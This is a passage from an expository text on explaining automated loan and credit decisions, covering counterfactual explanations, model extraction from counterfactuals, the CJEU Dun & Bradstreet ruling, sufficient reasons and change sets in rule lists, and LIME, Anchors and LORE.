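This choice can hide discrimination. In the law school experiment, the counterfactuals for the black students changed their race to white, which showed that the network's predictions for them depended on race. The counterfactuals for the white students came from the same network but never changed their race. Wachter and colleagues rightly conclude that a change of race in the closest counterfactual is evidence that race affected the output, but the absence of such a change is not evidence that race was irrelevant. They think statistical analysis of many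 decisions is generally better for finding systematic bias than explanations of individual ones.

### When the advice changes

Artelt and colleagues worry that similar people may get very different counterfactuals, which could be unfair. To measure this instability, they add random noise to an applicant's features, find the closest counterfactual again, and average the distance between the original counterfactual and the new one.

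Artelt and colleagues prove that, for a linear model with d features and independent noise of variance 1 in each, the average squared straight-line distance between the two counterfactuals is exactly d − 1. They conclude that instability grows with the number of features. But the noise grows too, since it moves the applicant by an average squared distance of d. The counterfactual moves only by the part of the noise parallel to the boundary, so it never moves further than the applicant did, which hardly seems unfair.

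Boundaries with corners cause more trouble. Suppose a lender approves anyone who earns at least 40,000 or owes at most 20% of their income. Two applicants each owe 30%, and they earn 29,000 and 31,000. By Manhattan distance, in the same units as before, the closest change that gets the lower earner approved is cutting debt to 20%, a distance of 1.0, while for the higher earner it is raising income to 40,000, a distance of 0.9. Their counterfactuals are 2.1 apart, even though the applicants themselves are only 0.2 apart.

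Artelt and colleagues give a general limit on such jumps. If two applicants are at most ε apart, and one of them is a distance D from the closest counterfactual, their counterfactuals are at most 2ε + 2D apart. They describe this bound as rather loose, because it assumes almost nothing about the model or the noise. Yet for the lower earner it gives 2.4, not far above the actual 2.1, so even a very simple model can come close to the worst case.

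They also describe two similar applicants, one of whom needs a minor increase in income while the other needs a major increase and several other changes. This can't happen if both receive their closest counterfactual and the same distance measures both the applicants' similarity and the size of the changes. If the applicants are at most ε apart, either could move to the other's position and then make the other's changes, so the distances to their closest counterfactuals differ by at most ε.

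This situation can arise if the search for one applicant gets stuck in a poor local minimum, or if the distance doesn't reflect how hard a change is. The lower earner in the example has to pay off 2,900 of debt, while the higher earner needs another 9,000 a year. Offering both applicants both options would solve the problem here. Artelt and colleagues instead recommend counterfactuals that meet the density requirement, which they found to be more stable than the closest ones.

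A counterfactual explanation describes the model in use when it is given, and the lender may change that model before the applicant can act. Suppose Dana follows her explanation exactly and spends a year raising her income to 40,000, while her debt stays at 40% of it. During that year the lender retrains its model on new loans, and the income weight falls from 0.80 to 0.78. Her score is now 3.12 − 2.0 − 1.2 = −0.08, and the lender turns her down again.

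The closest counterfactual is especially vulnerable to retraining because it lies on the boundary, where any drop in the score reverses the decision. The lender could give Dana a safer target by requiring a score of 0.4 instead of 0. She would then need an income of 45,000, which is 5,000 more than she needs today, but she would still qualify if the income weight fell to 0.72. No margin covers every possible new model, however. Wachter and colleagues offer only guidance based on the current model, which may "possibly" lead to a better decision later. A lender that wants to offer more would have to promise to honour its explanations for some period, even if the model changes.

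### Copying the model from its counterfactuals

A single counterfactual reveals little about a model, but several together can reveal its decision boundary. If Dana learns that either an income of 40,000 or a debt of 24% would have been enough, and she knows the model is linear, she can recover the lender's entire boundary by drawing a line through the two points. For a linear model with 20 features, 20 suitable points on the boundary are enough to determine it.

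Aïvodji and colleagues tested how well an outsider could copy neural networks this way. They trained networks on Adult Income (US census records), the COMPAS data and Default Credit (records of Taiwanese credit card users). The outsider submitted cases and received the model's output and one counterfactual for each. The outsider then trained a new neural network on these cases and counterfactuals. Aïvodji and colleagues measured its fidelity to the original on separate test cases.

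The table gives the results for an outsider who had cases like those in the training data but didn't know the original network's design. The last column shows a copy trained on outputs without counterfactuals.

| Dataset | 100 queries | 250 queries | 1,000 queries | Outputs alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 89.0% | 92.2% | 94.9% | 81.3% (8,059 queries) |
| COMPAS | 89.1% | 90.1% | 93.4% | 85.0% (1,192 queries) |
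| Default Credit | 96.9% | 97.5% | 98.0% | 88.5% (4,948 queries) |

Counterfactuals help because each one has a known output and lies near the decision boundary, where ordinary cases may be scarce. They also balance the data. If a lender denies 80% of applicants, a sample of its decisions contains few approvals, but each denied applicant's counterfactual adds one.

The comparison with outputs alone probably exaggerates this benefit. On Adult Income, the copy trained without counterfactuals predicted people's actual incomes with 76% accuracy. About the same share of people in the data earn at most $50,000, so the copy may have predicted the lower income for everyone. The same seems true of Default Credit. The COMPAS figures are more convincing, since a copy trained on 100 queries with counterfactuals did better than one trained on 1,192 without them.

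An outsider without realistic cases can still learn something about the model. On Adult Income, Aïvodji and colleagues generated cases at random from all possible inputs, and after 1,000 queries the copies' fidelity was only about 84% to 86%. When they generated cases using just the distribution of each feature separately, it was about 93%. Receiving several counterfactuals per query improved the copies further, so the diversity that gives Dana more options also helps someone trying to steal the model.

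The lender would have trouble noticing the theft. The attack needs relatively few queries and doesn't have to adapt them to earlier answers, so they can look like ordinary applications. The outsider could also spread them over several accounts. Publishing a rule list reveals the model from the start, but a lender that uses counterfactuals to keep its model secret may still lose that secrecy as the explanations accumulate.

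### When another applicant was approved

Geng and colleagues raise a different objection, that one customer's explanation can seem to conflict with another customer's decision. In their example, a bank denies a customer a loan and tells her to increase her income from 500 to 700 and reduce her open accounts from four to three. The bank approved another customer with the same income and number of accounts. The first customer doesn't know that the two differ in other features the model uses, so the bank seems to be asking her for changes it didn't require of someone else.

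Geng and colleagues also imagine that an insurer denies Bob life insurance and explains that he would have qualified if he didn't smoke. His friend Charlie smokes but got a policy. Geng and colleagues would prefer to give Bob a rule such as "everybody who smokes and has a blood pressure of at least 140 will be denied". The rule doesn't show Bob what to do, but it assures him that the insurer treats everyone who meets those conditions the same way. It also suggests why Charlie was treated differently, since his blood pressure must be below 140.

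Wachter and colleagues define a counterfactual as holding all other features constant, so it doesn't imply that smoking disqualifies everybody. "Without smoking, you would have qualified" is true of Bob even if Charlie, who smokes, qualifies because of his lower blood pressure. The two decisions contradict each other only if Bob reads the explanation as a general rule.

This shows that the counterfactual is true, but Bob's complaint is about fairness. He can't tell whether Charlie qualified because of his blood pressure or because he knows the manager. Telling him that other features also matter wouldn't help much, since that would be true of both fair and unfair insurers. A rule gives him something to compare with other people's cases.

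But Bob can rely on the rule only if it has no exceptions, which is much harder to establish than a counterfactual. One run of the model is enough to confirm a counterfactual, but confirming a rule means checking every possible combination of values for the features it doesn't mention. Geng and colleagues give the example of a dataset with 34 features, where a typical explanation uses ten. If each feature had ten possible values, a complete search for a counterfactual among ten chosen features would take up to 10¹⁰ runs, and checking a rule that fixes those ten features would take up to 10²⁴.

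Existing methods don't guarantee that a rule holds for every possible input, and their rules often turn out to be false. One method checks rules only against the cases in a database. On the Adult Income data, 97.4% of its rules had exceptions among all possible inputs. Another method, Anchor, searches only for rules that hold with high probability, and about 87% of its rules had exceptions. Some of these exceptions may be combinations of features that no real person has. Still, a bank that promised "everyone with these features is denied" based on such a rule could easily have to explain why it had approved someone who has them.

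Geng and colleagues use counterfactual search to find better rules. To test a rule, they fix its features and search for a counterfactual that changes only the others. If they find one, the rule has an exception, and the changed features show what to add to the rule. In their experiments, their best algorithm produced only rules without exceptions. An insurer could therefore give Bob both the counterfactual, which he can act on, and a tested rule, which he can compare with Charlie's case.

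### What EU law requires

Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactuals partly for legal reasons. In 2017 they argued that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, contained no binding right to an explanation of automated decisions. They wanted companies to give counterfactuals voluntarily, because these would help people without forcing companies to reveal their models.

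The Court of Justice of the European Union took a different view of the law in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her credit as too low. When CK asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached this result, it sent her a score that suggested very good credit and a statement that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. It cited trade secrets as its reason for not saying more.

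A court in Vienna appointed an expert, who thought CK should receive the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data got the same value. The expert also wanted her to see a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so she could check the information. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR required.

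The Court of Justice held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how a decision was made if it was based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The company must explain concisely and intelligibly the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, even when these are complex.

The Court held that neither the "mere communication of a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm", nor a detailed description of every step meets this duty, because neither would be sufficiently concise and intelligible. A lender therefore couldn't satisfy the judgment by sending Dana the weights of a neural network. The Court didn't discuss short rule lists, and its reasoning doesn't clearly exclude them. Three rules and a default do describe every step, but they may also be concise and intelligible.

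In the passage closest to counterfactuals, the Court wrote that the Vienna court "could, inter alia, find" it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK "the extent to which a variation in the personal data taken into account" would have changed the result. This permits such an explanation for profiling of this kind but doesn't require it. The Court didn't use the term "counterfactual explanation" or say how many variations a company should describe.

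One counterfactual might not be enough, because the judgment also requires an explanation that lets people understand which of their data the company used. "With a debt of 24%, we would have approved you" doesn't tell Dana that the lender used her income. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that people must be able to understand how the company used their data. The press release isn't binding, but a lender would be safer listing all the features and giving Dana several variations. After the judgment, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade association for financial services to inform its members of the right to information about credit scoring.

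The Court also limited the use of trade secrets as a defence, which a lender might raise if it fears someone will copy its model. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. National law can't impose a blanket ban on access in such cases.

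## Reasons and counterfactuals inside a rule list

A lender has to search for a neural network's counterfactuals, and gradient search can stop at one that isn't the closest. With a rule list, the lender can work out every counterfactual exactly, because the rules show which facts lead to which output. The lender can also find general statements that have no exceptions, such as "we deny anyone with high debt and no good income". A person can do this by hand in a few minutes if the list is short, but for a long list the problem is, in theory, extremely hard even for a computer.

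### Changing the output step by step

Suppose a list has denied someone. These steps find a set of changes that would lead to approval:

1. Pick a rule with the output "approve". (The default counts if it approves.)
2. Change whatever features would make all its literals true.
3. Look at the "deny" rules above it. If one of them would still fire, make one of its literals false without undoing step 2. Repeat until none of them fires.

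The "approve" rules higher up don't matter. If one of them fires first, the applicant gets the loan anyway.

Ana has missed a payment, has high debt, lacks a good income, and owns her home. To get a loan through rule 2, she needs a good income, and she also has to clear either the missed payment or the debt so that rule 1 doesn't fire. To get a loan through rule 3, she only needs to clear her debt, because she already owns her home and rule 1 can't fire without high debt.

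This gives three sets of changes: {debt}, {missed payment, income} and {debt, income}. The last includes income unnecessarily, since clearing the debt is enough. A set of features is a minimal change set if changing all of them can flip the output but changing only some of them cannot. Ana has two, {debt} and {missed payment, income}.

Clearing only the missed payment would not get her approved, although it appears in the rule that fired. Rule 1 would no longer fire, but neither would rules 2 and 3, so the default would still deny her. Making one literal of rule 1 false doesn't always get her approved, even though those literals together were enough to deny her.

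Ben has high debt, no good income, no home and no missed payment. Rule 1 can't fire for him unless he misses a payment. He can get a loan through rule 2 with a good income, or through rule 3 by buying a home and clearing his debt. His minimal change sets are therefore {income} and {home, debt}. The default rule that denied him has no literals, but his counterfactuals are as easy to find as Ana's.

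### Facts that settle the decision

Ana may also want to know which facts about her were enough to determine the output. A sufficient reason is a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the output whatever values the other features take. If we drop any value from the set, the output is no longer guaranteed.

One of Ana's sufficient reasons is {missed payment, high debt}, the conditions of rule 1. The other is {high debt, no good income}, which appears in no rule. It is sufficient because rule 2 can't fire without a good income and rule 3 can't fire with high debt. That leaves only rule 1 and the default, and both result in denial.

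To find this second reason, Ana has to look at the rules below the one that fired. In *No silver bullet*, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023) give a similar example with seven features and doubt that the average reader would spot the shortest answer.

Ben's sufficient reasons are {no good income, no home} and {no good income, high debt}. He therefore shares a reason with Ana, even though their decisions came from different rules. The lender could give them both the same explanation, and no other customer's decision would contradict it.

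The lender can't always give a sufficient reason for a decision by quoting the rule that fired. An applicant with high debt, a good income and no missed payment gets a loan through rule 2, whose only literal is "good income". But a good income doesn't guarantee a loan, because rule 1 denies people with good incomes if they have high debt and have missed a payment. Her sufficient reason is {good income, no missed payment}.

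The same policy can be easier to explain in another form. An earlier section derived an equivalent list that approves by default and has three "deny" rules: (1) missed payment and high debt, (2) no good income and no home, and (3) no good income and high debt. These rules are exactly the sufficient reasons for denial, so denied applicants can find all their reasons by checking which rules they meet, in any order. Ana meets rules 1 and 3, and Ben meets rules 2 and 3.

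This isn't always practical. The short list that compares two binary numbers would become exponentially longer if it included every sufficient reason for "yes". Even in the loan example, approved applicants now get only the default rule.

### How reasons and change sets fit together

| | Minimal change sets | Sufficient reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | {debt}, {missed payment, income} | {missed payment, debt}, {debt, income} |
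| Ben | {income}, {home, debt} | {income, home}, {income, debt} |

In each row, every sufficient reason shares at least one feature with every change set. If a reason and a change set shared no feature, the applicant could make the change while keeping the reason intact, and the output would have to both flip and stay the same, which is impossible.

A hitting set of a collection of sets shares an element with every set in the collection, and it is minimal if no smaller part of it is also a hitting set. The sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal change sets. If we fix a group of features that hits every change set, any way of flipping the output would have to change at least one of the fixed features, so the output can't flip. Conversely, the minimal change sets are the minimal hitting sets of the sufficient reasons. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva credit this result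 to recent work that built on a 1987 paper by Reiter.

Anyone who knows one column of the table can therefore work out the other. It also follows that changing a single feature can flip the output only if that feature is in every sufficient reason. Debt is in both of Ana's sufficient reasons, and income is in both of Ben's.

Ignatiev and Marques-Silva give an example where no single change would reverse a denial. With A, B and C standing for three facts about an applicant, their list amounts to "if A and B, deny; else if not C, approve; else deny". An applicant for whom all three are true is denied, and the sufficient reasons are {A, B} and {C}. These don't overlap, so the applicant has to change one fact from each to be approved, which makes the minimal change sets {A, C} and {B, C}.

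An applicant can have far more minimal change sets than sufficient reasons. Suppose a lender groups 40 features into 20 pairs and approves anyone who has both features of some pair. An applicant with all 40 features has 20 sufficient reasons, one for each pair. To lose the approval, she would have to lose at least one feature from every pair. A minimal change set removes exactly one from each, so she has 2²⁰ of them, or more than a million.

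### Why the problem is hard in general

In the loan list, breaking a "deny" rule never sets off another one. In other lists it can:

1. If not a and not b, deny.
2. Else if a and not c, deny.
3. Else if a and c, deny.
4. Else if b and not c, deny.
5. Else approve.

Suppose an applicant has none of the three features. Acquiring a would stop rule 1 from firing, but rule 2 would then fire. Acquiring c as well would stop rule 2 from firing, but rule 3 would then fire. The applicant therefore has to start again and acquire b instead. Rule 4 would then fire, but acquiring c as well would stop it. The only minimal change set is {b, c}.

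With three features, we could have tried all eight combinations. With 100 features, that would be impossible, and the step-by-step method could run into an enormous number of dead ends. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva proved that there is probably no fast method that always works. Their proof uses the satisfiability problem, which is to decide whether some combination of values makes every clause in a CNF formula (clauses joined by "and") true. This problem is NP-complete, and nobody knows a method that solves all cases of it quickly.

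The list above comes from the formula "(a or b) and (not a or c) and (not a or not c) and (not b or c)". As in Rivest's conversion of CNF formulas, each clause becomes a rule that denies the inputs that violate it, and the default approves. The clause "a or b" becomes "if not a and not b, deny". The list approves an input exactly when every clause is true, so it approves at least one input exactly when the formula is satisfiable. A fast way to decide whether an arbitrary rule list approves any input would therefore also be a fast way to solve satisfiability.

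*No silver bullet* extends this to applicants with a known decision. An applicant who violates one clause of the formula is easy to find, and the list denies that applicant. Deciding whether any change would get the applicant approved is then as hard as deciding whether the formula is satisfiable. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva also proved that no method can always find a sufficient reason quickly unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

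Finding the smallest counterfactual can be hard even when the lender already knows that one exists. A real lender has approved plenty of people, so it knows that Ana would get a loan if she changed all her features to match those of an approved applicant. But she may not need to change them all. Suppose each rule denies people who have a particular group of problems, such as high debt and no savings, and the default approves everyone else. An applicant who has every problem on the list could get a loan by solving them all. To solve as few as possible, she needs the smallest set that includes at least one problem from each rule. This is the hitting set problem, which is also NP-hard. Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025) use it in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* to prove that finding a smallest change set is hard for rule lists.

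Ordyniak and colleagues proved that finding a minimal change set or a sufficient reason is hard even when every rule has at most three literals. Both tasks become easy when every rule has at most two, because satisfiability has a well-known fast solution for clauses of that length. The loan list meets this limit, so both tasks are easy for it. Even with rules this short, the smallest change set can be hard to find, because it is NP-hard to choose the fewest items that include at least one from each of many pairs.

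### Decision trees are easier to search

Finding a smallest change set for a decision tree takes only polynomial time. Every applicant ends up at exactly one leaf, and reaching a leaf depends only on the tests along its path, whereas reaching a rule in a rule list also requires not matching any earlier rule. To find the closest approval, we count the tests the applicant currently fails on the path to each "approve" leaf and choose the leaf with the fewest.

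The loan tree described earlier has three "approve" leaves once we fix the order of its tests as debt, then income, then missed payment or home:

- high debt, good income, no missed payment
- no high debt, good income
- no high debt, no good income, home owner

Ana would have to change two features to reach the first leaf, two to reach the second and one to reach the third. Her smallest change set is therefore {debt}, as before.

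Finding a sufficient reason is also fast. We start with all of Ana's feature values and drop one. If an applicant with the remaining values can reach only leaves labeled "deny", we leave the dropped value out. Otherwise, we put it back. After we have tried each value once, the remaining values form a sufficient reason. It may not be the shortest one, and Ordyniak and colleagues show that finding the shortest is NP-hard even for trees.

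They find it counterintuitive that trees are easier to explain than rule lists, which look simpler. But "polynomial time" here means polynomial in the size of the tree, and a tree can be much larger than an equivalent list. The policy with 20 pairs of features takes 20 rules and a default. Any tree for it needs more than a million leaves, because each of the 2²⁰ applicants with exactly one feature from every pair needs a separate "deny" leaf. If two of them shared a leaf, the tree would also deny an applicant with the features of both, who should get a loan. Converting a list into a tree to make counterfactuals easier to find might therefore take too long to be practical.

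### Few rules or few changes

NP-hardness describes the worst case, so Ordyniak and colleagues also examined which aspects of a rule list make it hard to explain. They proved the problem is tractable when there are few rules, even if there are many features.

A simple calculation shows why this is plausible. For a chosen "approve" rule to apply, each "deny" rule above it must have at least one false literal. If there are ten such rules with up to three literals each, there are at most 3¹⁰, or 59,049, ways to choose which literals to make false. A computer can try them all, even if the applicants have 20,000 features. The theorem also covers long rules and sufficient reasons, but it doesn't guarantee that the general method will be fast in practice.

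Knowing that an explanation is small helps much less. Suppose we know that an applicant needs only three changes, but the list has thousands of long rules. With 1,000 features, there are about 166 million sets of three to try. For four changes, there are about 41 billion sets. Ordyniak and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions, no method can avoid this kind of growth for every list.

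The search is manageable if the rules are short and only a few changes are allowed. For yes-or-no features, the paper's algorithm picks a rule with the wanted output, makes the changes needed for it to fire, and looks for an earlier rule that still fires. If it finds one, it tries making each of that rule's literals false in turn, and abandons any route that needs more than k changes. With at most a literals per rule, the running time is proportional to aᵏ times the square of the list's size. For three literals and three changes, aᵏ is only 27.

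Sufficient reasons don't benefit in the same way, because even a very small one can be hard to check. An empty reason, with no conditions at all, means that the list gives every input the same answer. Confirming this is as hard as showing that a formula can't be satisfied, even with only three literals per rule. A counterfactual is much easier to check, since it takes only one run of the list.

### An experiment with 360 learned lists

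Ignatiev and Marques-Silva tested whether learned lists are as hard to explain as the theory allows. They took 72 public datasets, divided each into five parts, and used CN2, the sequential covering method, to learn a list from every combination of four parts. The resulting 360 lists had 6 to 2,055 rules. For every case in each dataset, they tried to find all the sufficient reasons and minimal change sets.

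They used a SAT solver, a program designed for satisfiability problems. Such programs can be slow in the worst case but are often very fast in practice. One of their methods uses the hitting-set relation to find both kinds of explanation together. For Ana, it could go like this:

1. The program fixes none of her features and looks for an applicant who would get a loan. It finds one, and reduces the differences from Ana to the change set {debt}.
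2. Every reason must now include debt, so the program fixes "high debt" and searches again. It finds an approved applicant with high debt, a good income and no missed payment. This gives the change set {missed payment, income}.
3. The program needs a set that hits both change sets, and tries {missed payment, high debt}. No applicant with both gets a loan, so this is a sufficient reason.
4. It tries the other minimal hitting set, {high debt, no good income}, and finds that this is a sufficient reason too.
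5. No other minimal hitting sets remain, so both collections are complete.

All three methods tested found every explanation for every case within the time limit of 1,800 seconds per list on an ordinary laptop, even though the largest list became a formula with almost four million clauses. One dataset had as many as 248,825 change sets in total.

The change sets were short, averaging at most 2.8 features. Sufficient reasons averaged between 1 and 15.8 conditions, depending on the list. Most cases had only one sufficient reason but many more change sets. People could therefore usually get a different output in several ways, each by changing a few features, while a complete reason for the output they got could be long, partly because it has to exclude every earlier rule that could have changed the output.

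A short change set can still be useless to an applicant. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva treated every feature as categorical, so any change to a feature counted as one change, however large or unrealistic. Their programs also considered every combination of feature values, including ones that no real person has. The experiment shows that exact explanations can be quick to compute, but not that people could act on them.

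### Do readable lists need computed explanations?

*No silver bullet*, by the same two researchers, argues that even "interpretable" models need software to explain them. It calls a model comprehensible if a person can find a sufficient reason for an output just by inspecting the model. The reason must guarantee the output and contain nothing unnecessary. The paper concludes that neither decision trees nor rule lists are comprehensible in general by this standard.

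To test this, they defined a simple way to construct a reason by hand. The reader takes the literals of the rule that fired and adds, for each earlier rule, the first literal that was false. These literals always guarantee the output, but some may be unnecessary. They applied this method to lists learned by CN2, then used a solver to remove as many literals as possible. On the worst dataset, about half the literals were unnecessary on average. In some individual cases, at least 80% were unnecessary, while many datasets had some cases with nothing to remove.

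For example, in the loan list, rule 3 fires for a home owner with no high debt, no good income and no missed payment. Rule 3 gives the conditions "home owner" and "no high debt", rule 1 adds "no missed payment", and rule 2 adds "no good income". But the first two conditions are enough, so the other two are redundant.

Even so, a careful reader could do better than this method. Rule 2 also approves, so the reader needn't explain why it didn't fire, and "no high debt" already rules out rule 1. An earlier part of *No silver bullet* skips rules with the same output, but its description of the experiment includes every earlier rule. If the experiment followed that description, the results exaggerate how much redundancy a sensible reader would leave in. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev conjecture that any fixed procedure for finding reasons by hand will leave unnecessary conditions for some lists.

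Defenders of rule lists can reply that nobody recommends a list with 2,055 rules for its readability. Sparse lists, which have only a few short rules, are easy to explain. In the list that CORELS found in the Broward County data, the 19-year-old man with five prior offences meets the first rule because of his age and sex, and the third because of his priors. Each of these rules is a sufficient reason for the prediction that he will reoffend. They share no feature, so a person can work out without a computer that the prediction would change only if his priors and either his age or his sex were different.

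Ignatiev and Marques-Silva considered including sparse lists in their 2021 experiment but left them out. The methods that learn such lists accept only yes-or-no features, and the lists were of no interest for the study because they have just a couple of rules and a few literals. The results therefore come from lists complicated enough to make explanation difficult, and they can't show that the short lists Rudin and others recommend need a solver to explain them.

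The disagreement is therefore mostly about the length of the list. A person can explain three rules by hand but not two thousand, and the lists a lender might want could have ten or twenty. *No silver bullet* reports redundancy by dataset rather than by number of rules, so its results don't show where explaining by hand becomes unreliable. The experiment also measured unnecessary conditions without testing human readers. Ana might find a longer explanation that follows the order of the rules easier to check than a shorter one she has to take on trust.

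A lender could publish its rule list and also give each applicant a computed reason, since the redundancy checks took a small fraction of a second per case. Because the solver works on the actual rules, the reason has no exceptions, unlike most of the rules that Geng and colleagues tested. Applicants could verify the reason against the published list.

### Conflicts and waste in learned rules

The rules in a decision set have no order, so each one fires independently of the others, which could make explanations easier to read off. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva, 2025) investigates when a rule that fires can serve as an explanation. The set must have no negative overlap, meaning that two rules with different outputs never fire for the same case. Any rule that fires then guarantees the output by itself. The guarantee is minimal only if the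 rule also contains no redundant literals.

Rules 1 and 2 of the loan list can conflict, as the first section showed, but Rules 1 and 3 cannot, since one requires high debt and the other excludes it. To find such conflicts, Siala and colleagues use a solver to check whether any possible case meets the conditions of both rules. The check can include background knowledge. For example, "if unemployed, deny" and "if salary over 50,000, approve" seem to conflict, but if the user specifies that unemployed people have no such salary, the solver finds no overlap. If the user leaves that fact out, the solver reports a conflict that can never occur.

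Lakkaraju and colleagues designed their method to limit how often rules overlap on the training data, but *No silver bullet* points out that the rules may still conflict on a new applicant with a different combination of features.

A rule set can contain redundant rules and redundant literals. A rule is redundant if other rules with the same output cover all its cases. For example, "if good income and home owner, approve" is redundant when the set also contains "if good income, approve". A literal, or single condition, is redundant if removing it leaves the set's coverage unchanged. If one rule denies people with high debt and a missed payment, and another denies people with high debt and no missed payment, the condition about missed payments can be removed from either rule without changing who is denied.

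Siala and colleagues found that widely used tools learn rule sets with one or more of these faults. They excluded rule lists from the study because they consider them inherently difficult to explain.

Decision trees avoid both conflicts and dependence on order, because each case follows exactly one path and that path contains every condition needed to guarantee the output. However, a path can also include many unnecessary conditions. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva give the example of a policy that approves anyone who has both A and B, or both C and D. In a list made by copying out the paths of a tree, an applicant with A, C and D but not B matches a rule with four literals, though C and D are enough. In the worst case, according to *No silver bullet*, a path tests every feature when one would have been enough.

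## Surrogate explanations, including rule lists fitted to another model

The exact methods in the previous section require the rules. A lender that uses a large neural network, or buys its decisions from another company, has no rules to work with. It can still run the model on many inputs and fit a surrogate to the outputs, either for inputs close to one applicant's or for all applicants.

### LIME: a weighted sum around one case

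Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which explains a single prediction in four steps:

1. Describe the case by simple components that are either present or absent, such as the words of a text or the patches of a photograph.
2. Remove components at random to create variants, and run the model on each one.
3. Give each variant the weight e^(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original case and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
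4. Choose at most K components and fit a weighted sum of them to the model's outputs, so that errors on nearby variants count most.

Suppose the lender's network makes the same decisions as the loan list. Changing any combination of Ana's four facts gives sixteen variants, counting Ana herself, so we can use them all instead of a random sample. Let the weight of a variant halve with each fact that differs from Ana's. With 1 for "approve" and 0 for "deny", the best fit is

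0.67 − 0.67 × (high debt) + 0.33 × (good income) − 0.22 × (missed payment) + 0.22 × (home owner).

The sum is 0 for Ana and would be 0.67 without her debt. If K is 1, only debt remains, which gives the surrogate from the first section, "We deny people with high debt and approve the others."

The same procedure gives Ben's income a weight of 0.67 and his debt a weight of −0.33, although the model is the same for both applicants. Each set of weights holds only for applicants similar to the one being explained, and LIME doesn't specify how similar they must be.

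The weights also depend on σ. If all sixteen variants count equally, debt and income matter equally for Ana, at 0.5 each. If σ is so small that only variants with a single change count, debt gets a weight of nearly −1 and the other three facts get almost none. By choosing σ, the lender could therefore make income look as important as debt, or irrelevant, without changing the model. With more features, LIME has to rely on random samples, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the sources of uncertainty in fitting its explanations.

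LIME can still expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it classified 94% of held-out test messages correctly. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, 99% of them in the atheism class, so the classifier had learned a quirk of the collection that its test accuracy did not reveal.

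### Anchors: a rule with a stated precision

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) later proposed rules instead of weighted sums in *Anchors*. An anchor is a rule that applies to the case and nearly always leads to the same output. Its precision is the probability that the model gives this output for a random variant of the case that meets the rule's conditions, and its coverage is the probability that a random variant meets them. *Anchors* required a precision of at least 95%.

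The search starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. If the sixteen kinds of applicant are equally common, "high debt" and "no good income" each have a precision of 75% for Ana's denial, "missed payment" has 62.5% and "home owner" has 37.5%. None is enough alone. With two conditions, "missed payment and high debt" and "high debt and no good income" both reach 100%, and these are Ana's two sufficient reasons.

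For a larger problem, the program estimates precision from samples and takes more samples when two candidate rules are hard to tell apart. It keeps the ten most promising rules at each length and returns the one with the greatest coverage among those that pass the threshold. There is a small chance, set by the user, that the rule's true precision is below 95%.

An anchor also depends on how common each kind of applicant is. Suppose only 4% of people with high debt have a good income and no missed payment. The model approves that 4%, but "If high debt, deny" still has a precision of 96%. The program could therefore return it as Ana's anchor, since it covers more people than either sufficient reason.

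Meanwhile, an approved applicant might receive the anchor "if good income, approve". Someone with high debt and a good income meets both rules. Ribeiro and colleagues thought such conflicts were possible but unlikely. Siala and colleagues reproduced their experiments on three datasets with four types of model, and found conflicting anchors in all twelve combinations. Between 0.25% and 9.38% of the pairs of anchors with different outputs could apply to the same input. For a neural network trained on the Adult Income data, 597 anchors produced 3,212 conflicting pairs.

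These results don't quite refute the original claim, which concerned the chance that an actual case meets two conflicting anchors. Siala and colleagues counted a pair if any possible input met both, even if no such person exists. The researchers also suggest that models that predict better have fewer conflicts, but on the lending data, the neural network had both the lowest test accuracy and the lowest share of conflicts.

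An anchor's conditions show where it applies, which LIME's weights don't. Ribeiro and colleagues simulated readers who used each explanation to predict the model's output for new cases. With anchors, the simulated readers were right 93% to nearly 100% of the time, depending on the data and the model. With LIME, those who ignored a new case's distance from the explained one were right 66% to 81% of the time. But anchors have narrow coverage, and an average anchor applied to between 1.1% and 28.6% of the test cases. An anchor can be almost useless near a decision boundary. For one man whom a model gave a 57% chance of earning more than $50,000, the anchor needed nine of his twelve features.

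### LORE: a rule and counterfactuals from the same tree

Ana could learn from her anchor why the model denied her, but not what to change. *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018) presents LORE, a method that provides both from a small decision tree.

LORE first generates examples on both sides of the decision boundary. It starts with copies of the applicant's data and alters them over ten generations, swapping values between copies and replacing others at random. In one run, each generation favours copies that are close to the applicant and get the same output from the model. In another, each generation favours close copies that get the opposite output. LORE then trains a tree on both groups, about 1,000 examples in total.

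Guidotti and colleagues illustrate the last step with a model that denies a loan to a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800. The clerk's path through the tree gives the rule "if age at most 25, clerk and income at most 900, deny". Four other paths end in approval. Two require the clerk to change one fact, by earning more than 900 or taking a different job, and the other two require two changes. LORE returns the two paths that require one change as counterfactual rules.

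A counterfactual rule covers a range of values, so the clerk learns more from it than from a single point. However, a rule that is true of the tree may be false of the model. The lender should run the model on the suggested change before offering it as advice.

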